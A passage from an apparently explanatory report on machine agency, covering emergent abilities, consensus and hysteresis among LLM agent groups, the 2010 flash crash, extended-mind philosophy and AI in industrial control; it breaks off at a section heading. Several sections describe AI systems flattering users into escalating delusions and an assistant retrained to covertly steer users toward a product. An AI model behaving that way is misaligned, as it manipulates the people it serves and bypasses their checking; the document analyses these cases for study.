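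Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from the way models were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the usual scores gave a model credit only for an answer that matched exactly. When they looked instead at the probability a model gave to each correct token, the improvement with size was smooth and predictable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the researchers who assembled BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had already noticed in 2022 that the jumps in their results disappeared when they allowed partial credit.

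However, some sudden jumps remain even when models receive partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss, or average error in predicting text, rather than by size. On certain tasks, models improved only once their loss fell below a particular value, and this threshold remained when they were scored with continuous measures.

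*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that neither side had considered. Training is expensive, so researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

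Suppose 40 per cent of networks succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next. If somebody trains one network of each size, the most likely result is that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds. They will conclude that the ability switched on between the two sizes, when only the odds of success have changed. The two clusters also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so coarse scoring had not created them. In one series, though, hardly any networks succeeded with fewer than three layers, and a group of highly successful ones suddenly appeared at three.

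*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a network at such a moment. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The copies were at most 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. At the same time, several of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next prediction, settled into a recognisable pattern, such as attending to the previous word. When the researchers transplanted these patterns into the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability. The timing of the jump varied randomly with the seed, but on average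 it came earlier in larger models.

The sceptics were therefore right about many of the original graphs, but wrong if they meant that no change is ever sudden. A single network can acquire a skill abruptly even though the probability of acquiring it rises smoothly with network size. Smooth averages can also hide many small jumps. In an artificial problem that Baherwani and colleagues designed, the network learned the parts of the solution one by one, each abruptly, in an order that depended on the random seed. A large model that learned thousands of skills this way would improve smoothly overall. The evidence comes mostly from small networks and narrow tasks, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. It also concerns skills rather than goals, and a model might suddenly learn to add without becoming more of an agent.

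### Why groups of AI agents agree

In a group, the underlying quantity can be how strongly the members influence one another. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether AI agents would agree on a label when they had no reason to prefer one. Half the agents in a group started with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their labels, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

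Let m be the number of agents that support k minus the number that support z, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they choose at random. If 30 agents in a group of 50 support k, then m is 0.2. An agent in that group chooses k with probability 0.60 if β is 1 and 0.77 if β is 3. Physicists use the same equation in a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

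Each agent's answer becomes part of what the next agent sees, creating a feedback loop. If all the agents answered at once, the expected value of m afterwards would be 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a slight majority shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. This makes 1 the critical value. The growth stops when m = tanh(βm), and solving this equation gives the size of the final majority.

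| β | Solution for m (taking the positive one) | Share of agents in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% (no majority) |
| 1.01 | about 0.17 | 59% |
| 1.1 | about 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | about 0.86 | 93% |

This is a continuous phase transition. As β rises past 1, the majority grows from nothing without skipping any values, but the growth is very steep. Raising β from 0.98 to 0.99 has no effect, while raising it from 1 to 1.01 creates a majority of 59 to 41. An observer who tested only β = 0.9 and β = 1.5 would report a jump from disorder to near-unanimity.

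Complete agreement needs a stronger majority force (β), equal to about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this level, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size, so in practice a large group never reaches it. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could be and still reach unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. On these figures, a group of 500 agents would stay divided on GPT-4o but become unanimous if a company switched it to GPT-4 Turbo.

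The newest of the ten models dates from June 2024, so their particular limits are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models, some much newer, and argued that the limit comes from perception. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but they got worse at detecting a weak majority as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each side, so that it no longer had to work them out from the list, its majority force stopped falling. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, two of the newer models, read the lists perfectly, and he found no limit for them.

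The experiment with the totals is good evidence about the cause, but Itkin's limits cannot be compared with the earlier ones. He counted a group as capable of consensus whenever its β was above 1, which guarantees a lasting majority but not unanimity. This partly explains why he puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80. He also reports that DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9 in groups of any size, and concludes that DeepSeek has no limit. By the stricter standard of De Marzo and colleagues, a β of 1.9 is enough for unanimity only in groups of up to about 45. A larger group would settle at roughly 97 per cent agreement, which is as good as unanimity for many purposes.

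Group size can have the opposite effect when agents have a bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents meet in pairs, try to say the same word, and remember their last five meetings. Small groups could settle on either of two words, depending on chance events early on. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Sometimes groups settled on a word their members had initially disfavoured. Agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, but groups of six or more tended towards "gay", which nobody would have predicted from testing only single agents or only groups of five.

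Agreement alone does not make a group an agent. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show one basic ingredient, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The groups in his experiment had no task. Their members came to agree much as the atoms in a magnet align, and passing tests for genuine group-level emergence requires more than that.

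### Changes that do not reverse

Some transitions do skip the values in between. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with real opinions, about which models have preferences of their own. This adds one term, h, for the agents' bias:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Suppose β is 1.5, most of the group supports opinion B, and something slowly increases the agents' bias h towards opinion A. At first very little happens, because each agent still sees a majority for B. When h reaches about 0.14, A still has only about 21 per cent of the group. Above that value no stable majority for B exists, and support for A rises to about 96 per cent without being able to settle anywhere in between. Returning h to 0.13 does not bring B back, because the agents now see a majority for A. The bias would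 have to fall to about −0.14 before the group flipped again.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Most household thermostats have a little of it by design. If the boiler comes on at 19.5 degrees and goes off at 20.5, then at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

De Marzo and Bellina's group tested for hysteresis by adding agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 that could. They gradually moved from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, then back. On whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex, agents running on Gemma 3 27B switched abruptly, and at different points in each direction. The group could hold either opinion with the same number of stubborn agents, although no single agent remembered anything. In another trial, the group adopted the opinion of 35 stubborn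 agents and kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect because the other agents' own bias was too strong.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports hysteresis in smaller models as well. Its 30 agents considered claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. Once permanent believers had brought the group to a consensus, the consensus lasted even after the researchers removed all of those believers. The gap between the outward and return paths was widest for the least plausible claims. With plausible claims, one of the two models tested showed no hysteresis.

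How quickly people give decisions to machines does not determine whether they could take them back. A steep but continuous transition may reverse as soon as earlier conditions return. A slow change may be irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already produced a sudden collective event that involved machines. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, stressed that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

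At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over 4 billion dollars. These contracts are bets on the future level of an index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created positive feedback, because any trading that its sales provoked made it sell faster. By a simple calculation, the loop would grow only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, so the program could not have sustained the loop unless other traders reacted strongly.

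By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth 1.9 billion dollars. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official figures for investors who were building up or reducing a position rather than trading in and out. The sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The disruption had meanwhile spread to other markets.

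The mechanism changed suddenly here, because traders who normally absorb one another's orders began to amplify a fall. The prices were real, so the measure was not misleading. Permission had not changed that afternoon. People noticed the fall at once but took much longer to understand it. The two American regulators published their staffs' explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, almost five months after the roughly 20-minute episode.

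The crash did not make the market an agent. If the market had been pursuing lower prices, it should have responded to the five-second trading pause by finding another way down, or by resuming the fall once trading reopened. Instead, the pause was enough to end the fall in the contract. The selling program was a better candidate because it had a target and kept working towards it as conditions changed. But it applied the same rule in a collapsing market as in a calm one, so in that respect it was no more of an agent than a thermostat.

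## Does a person working closely with a machine form one agent with it?

On the day of the flash crash, the investment firm's selling program ran by itself once the firm had started it. A writer or programmer who uses an AI assistant works much more closely with the machine. She types, the assistant suggests text or code, she accepts or rewrites it, and the next suggestion depends on what she did with the last one. Some philosophers think this coupling makes the machine part of the person's own agency, much as her memory is. Others think it creates a new agent that consists of both. Still others hold that the person remains the only agent, however good the machine's suggestions are.

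### Otto's notebook

The idea that a tool can be part of a mind owes most to *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). One of its examples is Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. If a chip in the player's brain rotated the shape, we would call that part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to judge the button differently just because it is outside her skull.

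Their better-known example concerns a museum on 53rd Street in New York. Inga hears about an exhibition there, remembers the address and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere, and he goes too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Saying that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address would add a step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who had once written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Only the difference between the notebooks explains why the twin walks to 51st Street instead.

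Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto, as an agent, consists of a body and a notebook. Not every tool qualifies, but the notebook does because Otto rarely acts without consulting it, can always get at it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition was necessary.

An AI assistant does not fit these conditions well. Much of what it writes is new, so the user cannot have accepted it in the past, and whether she accepts it automatically depends on how careful she is. A writer who lets every suggestion through comes closer to having an extended mind than one who questions each suggestion and so is using the assistant as a tool. On this account, the case for extension is therefore strongest where the person exercises the least control.

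In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) nonetheless treats language models as part of extended human agency. He considers them neither artificial agents nor mere instruments, because they help shape the purposes for which people use them. He also reports Haraldsen's serious objection that many digital products promote a company's interests, which may conflict with the user's. Nobody profits if Otto goes to the wrong street, but the maker of an assistant may profit from what its users write, buy or believe.

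### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. They parody this inference by asking, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerves, for example, are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of them. Showing that a notebook is part of a mind would require a theory of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition must involve content that does not depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, while a thought about a tree has its meaning without any such agreement.

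Clark's reply to the pencil joke, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, argues that a pencil can belong to a larger system that thinks without itself thinking, just as no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 but neurons are parts of something that does. This answers the objection about the pencil, but it doesn't explain when a connected thing is a part. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind, and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept it as logically possible and deny only that it occurs.

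Their evidence is out of date. To show that brains process information differently from devices, they pointed out that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and mobile phones cannot. Machines now do all three, though perhaps in a different way from brains. The argument could therefore still hold, but it can no longer rest on what machines are unable to do.

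Adams and Maher (Zed Adams, not Fred) offer a more useful condition in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that there is a fallacy, but hold that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Suppose a journalist publishes an article with a false figure that her AI assistant supplied. She has to print the correction and answer to her editor. The assistant will correct the sentence if she asks, but it has no reputation to lose and no later articles in which to be more careful. By this condition, most people who work closely with a machine today are using a tool, not forming one agent with it.

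### A new agent made of both

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) defends the bolder view that a person and a machine can together form a "functional hybrid collective agent". Traditional theories of acting together require shared consciousness or mutual commitment, which rules out machines. The paper instead requires that the parties' goals be aligned, that their abilities complement each other, and that their interaction be stable enough to continue despite errors and changing conditions. In its example, a radiologist learns how far to trust a program that detects tumours, while feedback from the radiologist improves the program.

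A hybrid agent requires continuous feedback in both directions between the person and the machine, so that neither process would run as it does without the other. If a doctor and a program each read a scan and somebody combines their answers, the two processes are running side by side, and good results don't make the pair one agent. This standard is meant to prevent "cognitive bloat", the absurd conclusion that a scholar's mind includes Google's servers whenever she searches for something.

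The paper requires that the person keep control over the goals of the whole system and be able to adjust the machine's behaviour to suit them. This is a sensible safeguard, but it weakens the case for a new agent. A satellite navigation system, for example, shares the driver's destination only because the driver typed it in. If the pair's goals are always the person's, her own agency, extended by a powerful machine, explains everything the hybrid agent was supposed to explain.

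The paper's examples of emergence do not help show that a person and a machine form one agent. In one, a hiring committee uses a program that rates some groups of applicants lower. The members gradually stop questioning the ratings and make more discriminatory decisions than they would have alone. This result is emergent, like the electricity wasted by the heater and the air conditioner, but neither was anyone's goal. In another, rescue drones abandon their standing orders during a flood to evacuate people first. Their operators already wanted to save as many people as possible, so the drones were pursuing the operators' goal by a better method.

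### When the person's feedback weakens

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) sort human-machine pairs by how complex the machine is, how much the two exchange, and how much control the person keeps. With a robot vacuum cleaner, the person makes nearly all the decisions. With a language model used as a collaborator, both contribute, but the two remain easy to tell apart. In what they call integrated hybrids, perception, control and decision-making are spread across both. This category includes future brain-computer interfaces and very close relationships between people and language models.

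Solé and colleagues regard integrated hybrids as both the most scalable and the most fragile kind of pair. Close contact helps a person correct mistakes quickly as long as she keeps monitoring the machine. If she is isolated, distressed or too attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages her, the same closeness amplifies errors and even delusions. They call the result a "humanbot" and stress that it can happen to intelligent people.

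A small difference in how much a person corrects may separate the two outcomes. Suppose a man overrates his business idea, and each exchange with a flattering chatbot would increase the excess by 20 per cent if he did nothing to resist, but he then corrects a fixed share of it. If he corrects 20 per cent, each round multiplies the excess by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and after 50 rounds only 13 per cent of it remains. If he corrects 10 per cent, the multiplier is 1.08, and after 50 rounds the excess is 47 times its original size. It grows whenever he corrects less than one-sixth of it per round. Real conversations are not this regular, but the example shows how a gradual decline in checking could turn negative feedback into positive feedback.

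None of this makes the pair an agent by Solé and colleagues' own definition, which is the capacity of a system to regulate its dealings with its environment so as to keep itself in existence. They express it as

J(π) = expected value of ∫ V(x, E) dt

A = |∂J/∂π|

Here x is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and V is how far the system is from breaking down. J is the total of V over a period of time under a given policy π. Agency, A, is how much J changes when the policy changes. It is high for a bacterium that will starve unless it swims towards sugar, and low for an assistant, because its makers can copy, pause or restart it without loss whatever it writes. Oddly, the measure also gives a low value to a novelist's choice between two endings, which makes little difference to her survival but is plainly deliberate. If we accept the measure anyway, nearly all the agency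 in the pair comes from the person, and a humanbot that is ruining that person's life is exercising it badly.

### The enactivist objection

Enactivists explain minds by the activity of living bodies that maintain themselves. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the most detailed enactivist argument that language models are not agents. It applies the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others set out in 2009. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and it is hard to say whether the system is the network, the text passing through it or the hardware underneath. It has no norms of its own, because nothing is at stake for it and its makers chose the measure of error used to train it. It partly meets the requirement that an agent be the source of its actions. It needs a prompt to start, but its output then becomes input, and engineers can add memory,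 planning and tools that let it do more without another prompt.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, such a model instead has structure that it has taken over from people's purposes. The text it learned from is full of human plans, and training on human ratings keeps its answers within limits that people find sensible. The two compare it to a library that talks. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, had described these systems as agency without intelligence, but they think the systems are intelligence without agency.

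Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) held an earlier and milder version of the view in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*. They held that machines lack direct personal agency because they have no intentions of their own, but that people can act through them by proxy, as a client acts through a lawyer. They still spoke of degrees of machine agency, depending on things like how varied a machine's activities are and how much it influences others.

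Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models change the agency of the people who use them. In assisted agency, a person states what she wants and the machine does it, as a member of staff might. In extended agency, she thinks with the help of an object, as Otto does with his notebook or a potter with clay. Barandiaran and Almendros coined the word "midtended" for a more intimate case, in which the machine intervenes while the person is still forming her intention. Somebody who writes without AI both produces the words and supervises them, stopping when a sentence is not quite what she meant. An autocomplete system that has adapted to a writer's style can finish a sentence before she has settled on it, and she may recognise it as her own although she never wrote it. A notebook does not intervene in this way, because its owner has to look things up in it.

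Functionalists define mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of. On this view, a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference from a picture of the world, and a language model can draw the same inference and tell her to take one. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that this philosophy makes it hard to deny that such systems are agents, but they argue that an output is not yet an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle by the wind is not reaching for it. A functionalist can explain that difference without mentioning life. If somebody moved the bicycle, a person reaching for it would change direction, but the wind would not. An AI agent that tries another route when one is blocked resembles the person in this respect.

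Part of the enactivists' evidence is also out of date. In 2024 they wrote that language models never notice their mistakes unless somebody prompts them to look. Reasoning models now question and correct their own intermediate steps, as the work on DeepSeek-R1 described earlier found. This does not affect the argument from self-maintenance, and Barandiaran and Almendros are right that an assistant's norms come from outside, so it is not an agent in their sense. Whether the assistant acts towards goals, and whose goals the pair's work serves, are still open questions.

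### Changing one goal at a time

We can approach that last question by changing each party's goal separately and seeing what happens to the result. Suppose a housing officer edits a 40-sentence letter that her assistant has drafted to tenants about a rent increase. At first she only wants to explain the increase. Then she decides to help tenants challenge it and tells the assistant. In the new draft, 36 sentences suit her new goal and four still suit the old one.

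Now suppose she keeps her original goal, but the company that runs the assistant retrains it to promote a budgeting app. Ten of the 40 sentences steer tenants towards the app. In both cases she picks sentences to check at random and corrects every unsuitable one she finds. The table gives the average results.

| Share of sentences she checks | Her goal changes: sentences that suit the new goal | The machine's objective changes: sentences that promote the app |
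|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 39.6 | 1 |
| Half | 38 | 5 |
| None | 36 | 10 |

Her goal alters the letter in every row because it shapes both her instructions and her corrections. The machine's objective alters the letter only through the sentences she does not check. If she checks everything, the assistant is an instrument or an extension of her agency. As she checks less, the letter begins to serve a second purpose, but that purpose belongs to the company that retrained the assistant. We can therefore explain why the letter serves two purposes without treating the pair as a third author.

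The table overstates her control in one respect. If the assistant left out the tenants' right of appeal, she could check every line, find nothing to correct, and still send a letter that served somebody else's interests.

It also assumes that her own goal stays the same, which midtended agency puts in doubt. Jakesch and colleagues tested something close to this in 2023. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions people expressed in their writing and those they reported in a survey afterwards. Because the assistant's bias had changed people's own views, they could not have removed its influence by checking the text against those views. The effect Barandiaran and Almendros describe is therefore real. But the bias came from the experimenters, and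 the experiment gives no reason to think that the pair of person and assistant had a goal of its own.

Evidence for a joint agent would look different. The housing officer, whose letters have always been soothing, might decide to be blunt, and the company might retrain the assistant to be blunt too. If the letters soon became soothing again because the assistant imitated her old letters and she imitated the assistant, the tone would belong to the pair, since it would have survived changes to both their goals. It might still be only a habit, but it would begin to look like a goal if somebody deleted the old letters and the pair found another way back to the same tone.

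### Do people and AI do better together?

The case for hybrid agents relies on the claim that people and machines can do together what neither can do alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did worse on decision-making tasks and significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, perhaps because people who know a task well can tell when to overrule the machine.

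Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the present generation of AI agents. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The language models, working alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did far worse, identifying one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

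Programmers have also misjudged how well they work with AI. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the results hard to interpret. By Clark and Chalmers' conditions, this reluctance to work without AI is better evidence of an extended mind than any gain in speed.

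Even good results would not have shown joint agency. A short-sighted driver can read a road sign with her glasses that she could not read without them. If two thermometers make independent errors of about one degree, their average will typically be off by about 0.7 degrees, and nobody thinks the thermometers have formed an agent. Combining sources whose errors differ improves accuracy whether or not the sources have goals. Poor results would not rule out joint agency either, since two people can run a restaurant together badly. In the medical and programming trials, the task was the same with or without AI, and the researchers did not vary either party's goal, so whose goal the pair was pursuing cannot be inferred from the scores.

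## What does industrial automation show about handing control to machines?

In a factory it is usually easier to tell whose goal a machine is pursuing, because a person entered it as a number. Engineers have been handing control of plants to machines for about a century, so if machines gained agency just by running longer and doing more on their own, industrial plants would be one of the first places to look for it.

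### Loops and set values

The basic unit of control in a plant is a feedback loop that holds some quantity at a chosen number, called the set value or setpoint. In place of the thermostat's on-off switch, many industrial loops use a smoother method called PID control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese company that makes control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If e is the set value minus the measured value, the controller's output u is

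u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

An engineer tunes the three constants. Suppose a tank should hold 2 metres of water and loses 10 litres a minute through a drain. The first term lets in 5 litres a minute for every centimetre that the level is too low. With that term alone, the level settles 2 centimetres too low, where the inflow equals the outflow. The second term adds up past errors, so it keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The third depends on how fast the error is changing, and it reduces overshooting by easing the valve back as the water approaches the right level.

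A PID loop cannot determine its own set value, and in a large plant another controller often supplies it. For example, one loop might hold the flow of steam into a heater at its set value, while a slower loop above it holds the temperature steady by changing that set value. Above both, advanced process control software uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond, and sends new set values to the loops below. People at the top decide what to make and how much. Their work is called supervisory control because they set goals and watch while machines do the moment-to-moment control.

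### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying underwater robots that people operate from a distance, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Later writers usually give it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
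| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A single number is too crude to describe the level of automation in most jobs. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a job into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A smoke alarm performs the first two and leaves the others to whoever hears it, while a sprinkler performs all four.

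At a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI program took over two valves from human operators in stages. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from liquids that boil at nearly the same temperature. As Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts, the plant's automatic controls could not cope with changes in the weather, so operators worked the two valves by hand. In August 2020 Yokogawa and JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, began a project to give the job to an AI program. At first the program proposed settings and the operators typed them in. From 17 January 2022 it set the valves itself.

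| Function | Before the project | While the AI advised | From 17 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors |
| Analysing it | Operators | AI and operators | AI |
| Choosing valve settings | Operators (level 1) | AI recommends, operators decide (level 4) | AI (level 7) |
| Entering the settings | Operators | Operators | AI |

Level 7 fits the last stage best, since operators could see what the valves were doing and stop the program, but did not have to approve anything. The plant skipped the levels at which operators would have approved each setting or had time to veto it. The change in permission was sudden but followed about 17 months of preparation.

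### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

Engineers trained the Yokkaichi program with a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. The training took place on a simulated plant, built from the real plant's design documents. The two companies then checked the program's choices against live data and past data, including data from times when something went wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The plant's existing safety functions stayed in place when the program took over, including interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting in unsafe conditions.

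The program had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. It ran for 840 hours through the rain and snow of January and February. According to Yokogawa, all of the product met the required standard and the operators had to do little more than watch. The test then continued for about a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 degrees. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the program used 40 per cent less steam than manual control had, and announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt it.

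These figures come from the company that sells the program and from its customer, and they compare it with people adjusting valves by hand, not with a rival controller. The claim of robustness is also less certain than it looks. According to the 2023 announcement, the program could run unchanged after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's later account, a new version began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old version might have worked, but engineers had revised it.

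The program surprised the people who worked with it. It could adjust both valves at once, which an operator could not, and it made movements that nobody at the plant had thought of. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. But the program had found a better way of earning a reward that people had designed, so its unfamiliar movements are not evidence that it had a new goal.

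### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's data centres went through a similar change. Much of a data centre's electricity goes to the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from its computers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. Some predicted energy efficiency, while others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending anything that would break the operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) notes that managers decided whether to follow the recommendations.

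The operators asked for more automation because carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Its improvement over past efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. The company restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The system also discarded any action it rated as low-confidence, and a separate controller on site checked every instruction. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time.

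Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explained how a system of this kind makes its choices. They used an algorithm similar to Google's at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and considered 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water. It threw out combinations that it predicted would break a limit and gave each of the others a score:

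score = μ + ασ

Here μ is the predicted energy use, σ is how much the predictions of several separately trained networks differ, and α sets the degree of caution. The system usually picked the combination with the lowest score. If α is 1, a combination with a predicted use of 100 units and a σ of 10 scores 110. Another with a predicted use of 103 units and a σ of 2 scores 105, so the system would usually pick the second. Always avoiding uncertain combinations would teach the system little, so it occasionally subtracted ασ instead of adding it. The scores then become 90 and 101, and the system is more likely to try the uncertain combination and find out how good it is.

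To allow for the weather, Luo and colleagues alternated between their system and the building's usual rule-based controller, switching daily in one method. Their system saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. These savings are smaller than those Google announced, but the comparison is fairer because the baseline was a working industrial controller operating in similar conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It does not count Google's data centres without a public first-hand source showing that Google used reinforcement learning rather than ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues' remark that the algorithms are similar partly answers that doubt.

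Whether the system counts as an agent depends more on its daily retraining than on the name of the method. Luo and colleagues retrained their system every day on all the data so far. If a chiller began to respond differently, the system could learn this and change its settings. The cooling system, with its retraining included, is therefore a good candidate for passing Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which the thermostat alone failed.

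### Operators who only watch

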